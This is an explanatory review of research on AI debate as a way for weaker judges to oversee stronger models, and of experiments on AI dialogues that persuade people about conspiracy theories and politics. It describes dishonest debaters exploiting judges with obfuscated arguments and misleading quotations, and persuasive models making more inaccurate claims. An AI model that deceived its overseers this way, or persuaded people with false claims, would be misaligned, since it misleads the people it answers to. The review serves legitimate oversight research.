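A full answer to the holiday question would compare every destination in every respect, but a debate follows only one line of argument, which the two systems choose as likely to decide the matter. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best first move depends on an enormous number of possible games, but a novice who can count the final score learns something about that move by watching two experts play one game.

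They also give an example from mathematics. Suppose a system claims to have counted the primes below a million. A judge who can test only one number at a time would need about a million tests to check the total. In a debate, the system must also give the count for each half of the range. If its total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and a second system says which. They then divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test.

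Irving and colleagues generalized this with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They imagined a judge limited to calculations whose length grows moderately with the size of the problem. This judge can solve problems in the class P alone. It can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once supplied, if it has one adviser. With two perfect debaters, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains both other classes and includes perfect play in many board games. The proof assumes ideal debaters and a judge that never makes a mistake, so it does not show that debate works with people.

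The original scheme could also require an honest debater to do a calculation too long to complete. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced versions in which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent that does far more.

The 2018 paper included one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple AI model that could see only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two systems that could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels. The first argued for the true digit, and the second argued for a false digit it had committed to in advance. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, but it was only 74.4% when the second system could win by getting the judge to name any wrong digit. The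 second system could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, and later experiments used quotations in much the same way.

### Are people good enough judges?

Irving and colleagues worried that people might fail as judges where a simple program succeeds. A false opening statement could be hard to correct if it matched what the judge already believed. A judge might also understand each step of a long debate without noticing a flaw in the argument as a whole.

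Irving and Askell developed this concern in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that whether honesty wins depends partly on human psychology, and that only experiments on people can settle the question. They expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. Judges who correct a bias when someone points it out could reach conclusions they would not have reached alone, but a judge who welcomes agreeable evidence would reward the systems for supplying it. Debate may therefore work with judges above some threshold of ability and make matters worse with those below it, although Irving and Askell called this only an intuition.

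AI systems could not yet debate well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would play the two debaters and the judge. The researchers would need to know the right answer, and the wrong answer would have to be plausible. The debaters would have to know more than the judge, but the judge would still need to be able to check some facts. Incidental cues, such as a long pause to invent a story, should not reveal which debater was lying.

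Irving and Askell had tried a few such debates informally, using questions about theoretical computer science. In one, the layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest expert never realised what the misunderstanding was. To address this, they let the judge ask questions in the next debate. They also hoped researchers could find or train unusually good judges, much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals.

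### Short debates that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested the simplest form of debate, with one argument on each side. They hired writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for either the right or the wrong answer to questions about them. The writers supported each argument with up to three short quotations. Then 194 other people tried to choose the right answer with 90 seconds to look at the story. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help.

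One possible reason was that the writers had not replied to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also gave the 16 judges up to five minutes for each decision and let them decline to answer. When judges had little incentive to decline, they were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference could be due to chance. In a sample the researchers examined, the arguments for right answers were better on average than those for wrong answers, but this did not make the judges more accurate.

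These judges could look for the answer in the story themselves, so they did not depend on the debaters the way a supervisor might on a much more capable AI system. They were also right about three quarters of the time without any arguments, which left less room for improvement.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection but did not let judges see the story. The debaters, mostly students on New York University's debating team, could quote short passages from it. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could not invent one. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

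The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time, while the judge questioned them. With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0, and revealed only about 3.5% of the story.

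Judges gave a probability for each answer, and the researchers scored them with this formula:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who assigns 80% probability to the right answer scores about −0.3 before the deduction for extra rounds, while one who assigns it 20% scores about −2.3. Confident errors therefore lower a judge's score sharply. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges in consultancies chose the right answer 74% of the time, but they would have scored better, −1, by assigning 50% to each answer at the start and stopping.

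Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, replaced the human debaters. Judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. One reason was that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Dishonest GPT-4 consultants fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. GPT-4 also quoted less of the story and often repeated passages the judge had already seen.

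Michael and colleagues examined about two dozen human debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer. In 46% of them the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. The researchers blamed rhetoric and style for only 8%, or about two debates. This is only weak evidence that style hardly matters, because a judge may not know that a confident manner influenced them. The judges also started with no strong opinion about the stories, unlike most people judging a dispute about politics.

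### AI debaters that choose persuasive arguments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid the stories from judges but used stronger AI debaters. Each debater wrote 16 versions of an argument, and another model selected the one most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help. Khan and colleagues had kept 21 of their 30 recruits, partly based on the quality of the recruits' explanations, so these may have been better judges than most.

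The table compares accuracy in the experiments so far. Only the judges in the first row could look at the story. A dash means the researchers did not test that condition.

| Debaters and judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judged by people, two turns (Parrish and colleagues) | 75% | – | 72% |
| People judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74% | 84% |
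| GPT-4 judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80% | 78% |
| AI judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judged by AI (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

To find out whether more persuasive debaters would make judges more or less accurate, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 AI debaters with an AI judge. They rated the debaters with the Elo system used in chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins:

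expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. Each debater received one rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. The difference between the two ratings measures how much arguing for the right answer helps, because the same system argues both sides.

Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Judges were also more accurate when two copies of a persuasive debater faced each other. In consultancy, however, selecting more persuasive arguments helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, so judges became less accurate. The difference seems to come from having an opponent, who can quote whatever a dishonest speaker leaves out.

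However, the more persuasive debaters in this experiment also tended to use more genuine quotations, which improve an argument's quality as well as its appeal. The researchers also limited every argument to 150 words after finding that their AI judge preferred longer ones, so the results don't show what would happen if debaters could win by writing more.

### How much of the gain comes from quotations

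*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises Michael and colleagues' explanations for succeeding where Parrish and colleagues had not: the debates were longer, the judges could ask questions, and the judges could not read the story at all. Khan's results make the second explanation less likely, because human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Extra rounds did not make AI judges more accurate either. The hidden story is therefore the most plausible explanation, though no experiment changed only whether judges could read it.

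A debater can help a judge who cannot see the story just by finding the right passage. Khan and colleagues tested this by giving AI judges quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. Judges did best with quotations alone, worse with both, and worst with arguments alone, because a liar could then describe events that never happened. The debaters' own words therefore helped the wrong side on balance, which resembles the earlier finding that people benefited from quotations but not from arguments.

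A genuine quotation is useful because its wording does not depend on the speaker's honesty. A dishonest debater can still choose a misleading passage, but an honest opponent can respond by quoting the sentence that follows it. Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. In many real disputes, the judge would have to decide both whether a quotation is accurate and whether its source is reliable.

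### Debates in which the judge sees everything

Future AI systems may be better at reasoning than their supervisors, not just better informed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this situation on nine sets of questions, with AI models as both debaters and judges. Some questions came with an article that only the debaters could read. Others, including mathematics and logic problems, gave the judge all the information the debaters had.

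Debate made judges more accurate than consultancy did on every kind of task. But consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge working alone is a harder baseline. When an article was hidden from them, most judges were more accurate with debate than alone, though they did better still when they could read the article themselves. On problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, one judge improved slightly with debate and another showed no reliable difference. The weakest judge did worse with debate, and so did a judge that was the same model as the debaters.

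Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI system argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the system when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent was present, they rejected its wrong answers much more often, but also rejected some right ones. Debate may therefore be most useful for catching a system's own mistakes, even if it doesn't make the judge more accurate overall.

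The truth advantage also appeared in these experiments, since every debater was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. But unlike in Khan's study, the advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive. Developers had already trained these models to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. The researchers also instructed the models to debate but did not train them to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) later trained models to win in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

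Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version of debate, one AI system solves a programming or logic problem, and a second, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker AI judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge.

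In three pairings, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the other two, debate made no difference. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones, because a critic who is no better has little to tell the judge.

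The critic's knowledge also helped only when the judge checked its claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judges checked much less once a critic was involved. They treated its disagreement as testimony, or what persuasion research calls a cue, instead of examining its argument. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

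Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. The critic's superiority and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. None of the judges was human, and people may respond differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate made people more accurate even without a hidden text.

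### False arguments that nobody can pin down

The example with prime numbers works because the second system can tell which half of the range contains the mistake. In December 2020, in the post *Debate update*, Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which arises when the honest debater cannot locate the mistake. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which at least one step must be false, but neither side knows which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot show the judge where the argument fails.

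Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. A computer can quickly show that it is not, but finding its divisors may be impractical. The debater splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no actual divisor. At least one of these claims is false. If only one is, an honest opponent who has to name it will usually guess wrong, and the debate will then move to a range that really is empty. A judge could run the quick test for primes here, but most questions have no such test.

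The difficulty undermines the original premise because it makes lying easier than refuting the lie. It also affects later proposals. According to Elasky and colleagues, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on an assumption about obfuscated arguments when it argues that debate could help produce honest AI systems.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true and does not have to find a false one. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something the judge can check.

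In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 statements a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover does not know where the divisor is either, so it cannot easily show that any of these estimates is wrong. Yet if the statements were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The argument therefore fails to establish its conclusion, although nobody has found the false step.

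Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this game without doing much more computation than its opponent, but only under certain conditions. The main one is that a true claim must have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. A true claim that depends on a thousand steps, each almost certain, could fail in the same way as the false claim about the prime number.

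## 2024 to 2026: AI dialogues that reduce conspiracy beliefs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied people who already believed a conspiracy theory, which explains events as the secret work of powerful plotters. These people were a harder audience than the judges in the debate experiments, who mostly had no opinion about the questions they had to settle. Many psychologists thought people hold conspiracy beliefs because they satisfy a need, such as a need for certainty or control, in which case facts should make little difference.

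Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they did not address believers' own reasons. Two people who think the US government staged the 11 September 2001 attacks may rely on different evidence, and a committed believer often knows more details than the person arguing with them. A language model can draw on information about almost every popular theory to answer the particular evidence a person mentions.

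Their two experiments, with Americans recruited online, followed the same steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, summarised the theory in one sentence, and participants rated how sure they were that it was true, from 0 to 100.
3. The treatment group had three rounds of written conversation with the model, which had their reasons and their rating, and instructions to "very effectively persuade" them. The control group discussed firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs.
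4. Everyone rated the same sentence again.

The analysis included only people whose first rating was at least 50. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversation took 8.4 minutes on average. The conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Belief in the treatment groups fell by about 20% of its starting level, so a typical person who began at 80 ended at about 64. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most of the treatment group still leaned towards their theory, but less firmly. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

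In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) examined data from a public website where anyone could argue with the chatbot. Afterwards, 61% of visitors were less sure of their conspiracy theory, 23% were as sure as before and 17% were more sure. The increase among the 17% is poor evidence of a backfire effect, because the site had no control group and some visitors were probably joking.

### Two months later

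Costello and colleagues surveyed participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no reliable change in belief since the end of the conversation. The result held even when they assumed that the 14% who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief. The effect was unusually durable, since the persuasive effects that Coppock studied had typically shrunk by at least half within ten days. In line with the elaboration likelihood model, Costello and colleagues took the persistence as a sign that participants had thought about the arguments.

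The conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that the AI had not discussed. Participants rated 15 well-known theories before and after. Average belief fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. For theories that a person had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's fall looks like regression to the mean, since people had rated these theories highly the first time. The difference between the groups, about 6 points, is therefore the better estimate of the spillover, and it was still about 5 points two months later.

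In the second experiment, participants who had argued with the AI said they would be more likely to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. They were not reliably less willing to join a protest in support of it, but few had been willing in the first place.

A model can persuade people with invented facts, so the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims from a sample of conversations. The fact-checker rated 127 of them true and one misleading.

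### The expression of concern

In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while a journal investigates. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had learned that some of the reported numbers were hard to reproduce from the public data. They then found that they had not applied the screening criteria consistently with the article's description. An error in merging code had also added extra rows to the published data. The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

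Independent experiments offer some reassurance because they use new data, which the earlier errors don't affect. Nyhan, who had reported the original backfire effect, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

On 29 September 2026 the authors added corrected files to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The primary analyses now include 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the original article. The revised summary still reports that conspiracy beliefs fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. The authors have also prepared corrected figures and new supplementary materials, but *Science* does not appear to have published a formal correction as of early December 2026.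 The results above come from the original article, so some may change slightly.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The dialogues combined evidence with length, politeness, personal attention and the apparent neutrality of a machine, and any of these might have changed people's minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied one feature at a time in *Just the Facts*. Their first experiment, with 1,290 believers, compared the usual dialogue with seven variations.

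| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| The AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| The sentence they rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| They gave their first rating before explaining their evidence | 10.3 |
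| The AI tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last variation differed reliably from the usual dialogue. The 2025 version of *Just the facts* called that variation's result a "null effect", but in the 2026 analysis the fall of 3.8 points is too large to be explained by chance. Some of the fall may be ordinary drift, because this experiment had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic.

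The two variations in how people rated their belief address a possible flaw in the 2024 study. In that study, the sentence participants rated often included their own evidence, so someone might have lowered their rating because one piece of evidence was wrong, while still believing the theory. But belief fell just as much when the sentence left that evidence out.

In the version without evidence, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied mostly on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the person to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 11 September. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other variations, but was as friendly as in the usual dialogue. When the AI aimed only to inform, or kept its replies short, it was much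 less friendly than in the usual dialogue but just as persuasive. So friendliness seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for a large effect.

It is less clear which part of the evidence mattered, because the instructions banned reasoning and alternative explanations as well as facts. The AI could not point out a contradiction or suggest an innocent cause for a suspicious event. An AI that calls a belief false but won't explain why may also seem evasive, so some of the drop in effect could be due to participants trusting it less.

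The other variations may have had modest effects too. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, which is more than half of the whole effect. For example, warning people that the AI would try to persuade them could have made the AI somewhat less persuasive without the researchers noticing.

The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary to reduce belief. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, 11.8 after a single message written for that person, and 1.4 after a conversation about something else. The single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

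### Replying to a person's own reasons

The single message still answered the participant's own reasons, so neither experiment tested whether tailoring matters. The experiments also mostly concerned well-known theories, which plenty of evidence already contradicted. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) examined new theories soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Short conversations with an AI reduced belief in these theories too, although the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives in the days after the attack on Trump.

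Tailoring to a person's values seems to add little. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The AI checked each person's claim and tailored its case either to the information behind the claim or to the person's values. Both versions reduced belief by about the same amount, and by more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong.

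### Evidence and expert authority

Costello and colleagues also had a language model rate the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies. Belief fell further when the message relied more on facts and rebuttals, and when it cited more sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy were not linked to larger drops in the main analysis. The researchers did not assign these strategies separately, so other differences between the conversations could explain the pattern.

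The result for sources and experts complicates the claim that evidence reduced belief. A person who gives up a theory because the AI reports that engineers reject it is relying partly on a cue. That can be sensible, but it differs from following an argument about how steel behaves in a fire. The associations for rebuttals and for experts did not reliably differ in size.

Participants whose belief had fallen mostly gave facts and logic as the reason. Their answers are some evidence that facts and logic persuaded them, but people can be wrong about what changed their minds, and it is more respectable to credit the facts than the AI's confident tone.

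### When people think the AI is human

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI changes people's minds because they regard it as impartial. If so, it should persuade them less when they think it is a person. About half of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory, and the rest described another belief that most experts reject. All of them talked to GPT-4o, but some thought they were talking to an AI and others to "an expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and the other beliefs by about 5. Whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or an expert made no reliable difference.

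The experiment does not show that sources are unimportant, because people may trust both of the sources it compared, an expert and an AI. Hovland and Weiss, by contrast, had compared Oppenheimer with *Pravda*. The expert label was also only partly convincing. In comments afterwards, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a different result for theories about COVID-19. The researchers gave the model the same instructions for both groups, but introduced it to one group as an AI and to the other as a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Belief fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human one. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants considered the supposed human more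 neutral, which may explain the difference.

However, Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Nobody in the AI group could be excluded for this reason, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. If the doubters were generally more suspicious, removing them would make the human label look more effective than it was. The excluded people resembled the remaining participants in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers could not compare everything that might matter. The study also differed from Boissin's in topic and date, and people may have become more wary of chatbots in the meantime.

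Other evidence suggests that trust affects how much people change their minds. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that an AI was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. When Costello and colleagues pooled three of their experiments, the effect of the dialogue grew by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI. But the effect was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust, so trust seems to have acted as a cue that increased the arguments' effect without being necessary for it.

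### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Theories about Jewish plots are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice, so they might be especially resistant to facts. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. One group discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another discussed working from home. A third group read only that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory.

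The third group helps answer the common objection that participants lower their ratings because they have guessed what the researchers want. The bare statement made the researchers' view obvious but gave no reasons. The dialogue reduced belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated conversation, and by 9.3 points compared with the bare statement. The statement alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points compared with the unrelated conversation, so social pressure probably accounts for less than half of the effect.

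The study also shows why it is hard to write one correction for everybody. Of the claims participants made in support of the "Great Replacement", a theory about a plot to replace white populations, 60% were each made by only one person.

Correcting the theories did not generally make people like Jews more. On a scale from 0 to 100, favourability rose by less than one point overall compared with the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. It rose by 7.3 points among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view.

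Rabb and colleagues surveyed 896 of the participants again about a month later. Average belief had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 after the dialogue and was now 70.3, so 80% of the original fall remained. But belief in the control group had also fallen in the meantime, which narrowed the gap between the groups. A separate calculation, based on how far each person's belief had moved at first, suggested that about half of the effect had lasted. The effect was less durable than in the 2024 study.

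### Could participants recognise good evidence?

A chatbot can also weaken beliefs without supplying any facts. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, people who believed a theory fairly strongly either talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons and doubts, or reflected on these alone. Belief fell in every group. Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, since the researchers had selected people with high ratings. Reflection also reduced belief in ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, about as much as it reduced belief in conspiracy theories. If reflection weakens beliefs regardless of whether they are true, it is not a reliable way to correct false ones.

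In the 2024 study, both the treatment and control groups wrote out their reasons, so that cannot explain why the treatment groups changed their minds. The AI's evidence probably caused most of the change. But this doesn't show whether people responded to the evidence as strongly as they should have, or whether they would have responded differently if it had been false.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how strongly participants responded. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. If these scores are treated as percentage probabilities, a person who moved that far would have gone from odds of about 4.1 to 1 in favor of the theory to about 1.9 to 1. She would have treated everything the AI told her as only about twice as likely if the theory was false as if it was true. That is a weak response to the case against a faked moon landing, for example. Responses varied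 widely, and 23% of those who began above the midpoint ended below it, while others hardly moved. Still, many participants seem to have given good evidence too little weight.

The 2024 study includes one small comparison between true and false theories. In 1.2% of cases, participants had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not reliably change, and this result differed from that for the other theories. But the group was so small that the estimated change ranged from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The model may also have confirmed that these conspiracies were real, in which case the difference reflects the AI's knowledge and not the participants' ability to tell true theories from false ones.

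The fact-check has the same limitation, because it indicates that the AI's claims were mostly true, not that readers could tell. In one conversation, the AI cited a US government agency for the claim that steel in the World Trade Center reached temperatures of up to 1,000°C. A reader can see that this is specific and relevant, but few people would know whether the number is right, and a false number would look much the same. Removing the evidence therefore shows that people need something that looks like evidence. Testing whether it also has to be true requires having an AI argue for false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* and found no consistent advantage for true claims.

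## 2025 to 2026: Why AI persuades: the number of factual claims

Conspiracy beliefs fell much less when Costello and colleagues stopped the AI from using evidence. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes AI persuasive on ordinary political questions. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured each effect by comparing these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

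A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about three points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, so it was less durable than the effect of the 2024 conspiracy dialogues.

### Facts, stories and values

In each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The basic one was "Be as persuasive as you can". Another was to present plenty of facts and evidence, and a third was to tell stories. A fourth was to use moral reframing, which meant tying the position to values the listener already held. A fifth was to use deep canvassing, a method of some door-to-door campaigners, which meant asking open questions and listening without judgement.

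The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The runner-up beat the basic instruction by only 1.4 points. Storytelling was less persuasive than facts, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. These techniques may still work well for human campaigners. Deep canvassing depends on the listener feeling that the other person cares, and people may not feel that about a chatbot.

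The table compares the instruction to use facts with other ways of making an AI more persuasive.

| What changed | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (two Llama models) | 2.3 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
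| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personal information made little difference, although many people fear that AI will tailor political messages to each voter. The researchers tried several methods, including training models on participants' ages, party loyalties and stated reasons, and none increased persuasion by more than a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, a chatbot without a profile can still answer a participant's objections, so Hackenburg's comparison measures only what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation.

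### The gain per claim

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. They call this number information density, and it includes both true and false claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten under the other instructions.

Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, on average by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects. That figure applies to differences between the average effects of models, instructions and training methods, not to why one person changes their mind and another does not.

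The researchers randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, so the results also don't show that adding one more fact to a conversation would add 0.3 points. A model that concentrates on evidence also tells fewer stories and asks fewer questions, and its claims may be more relevant as well as more numerous.

### Tests on voters and newer models

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. As in the conspiracy experiments, the AI was less persuasive when the researchers banned it from using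 facts.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, argue that such a ban may simply make a model worse at conversation. They instead compared a plain instruction to persuade with Hackenburg's instruction to use facts. In two experiments with 19,145 people, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants, the instruction to use facts did not make the models more persuasive overall. In the second experiment, it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points, though that increase may be due to chance.

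The instruction made the models cite more sources and numbers, but conversations that relied more on these did not produce larger changes of opinion. Suggestions for action, such as signing a petition, were associated with much larger changes. This may be because a model is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already changed their mind. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent evidence was on a five-point scale rather than counting claims, and they covered two issues, while Hackenburg covered hundreds. Even so, their results make it doubtful that asking for more facts will make every model more persuasive.

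Newer models may also make more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message with Hackenburg's persuasion prompt, compared with 0.70 in the earlier experiments.

### More claims and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate claims.

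The share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. It made more than 25 claims per conversation with this instruction, so a participant heard at least 15 accurate claims and nine inaccurate ones. Under the other instructions, it would have made fewer than eight accurate claims and about two inaccurate ones. Participants therefore heard about twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

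The same pattern appeared between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings had an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In those conditions the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% inaccurate across all conditions.

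A model can be more persuasive without being less accurate. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but not more persuasive.

False claims could be part of the reason the AI was persuasive, since an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to fabricate information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the usual instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test of how well false claims persuade, because the model mostly ignored the instruction to fabricate, and its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

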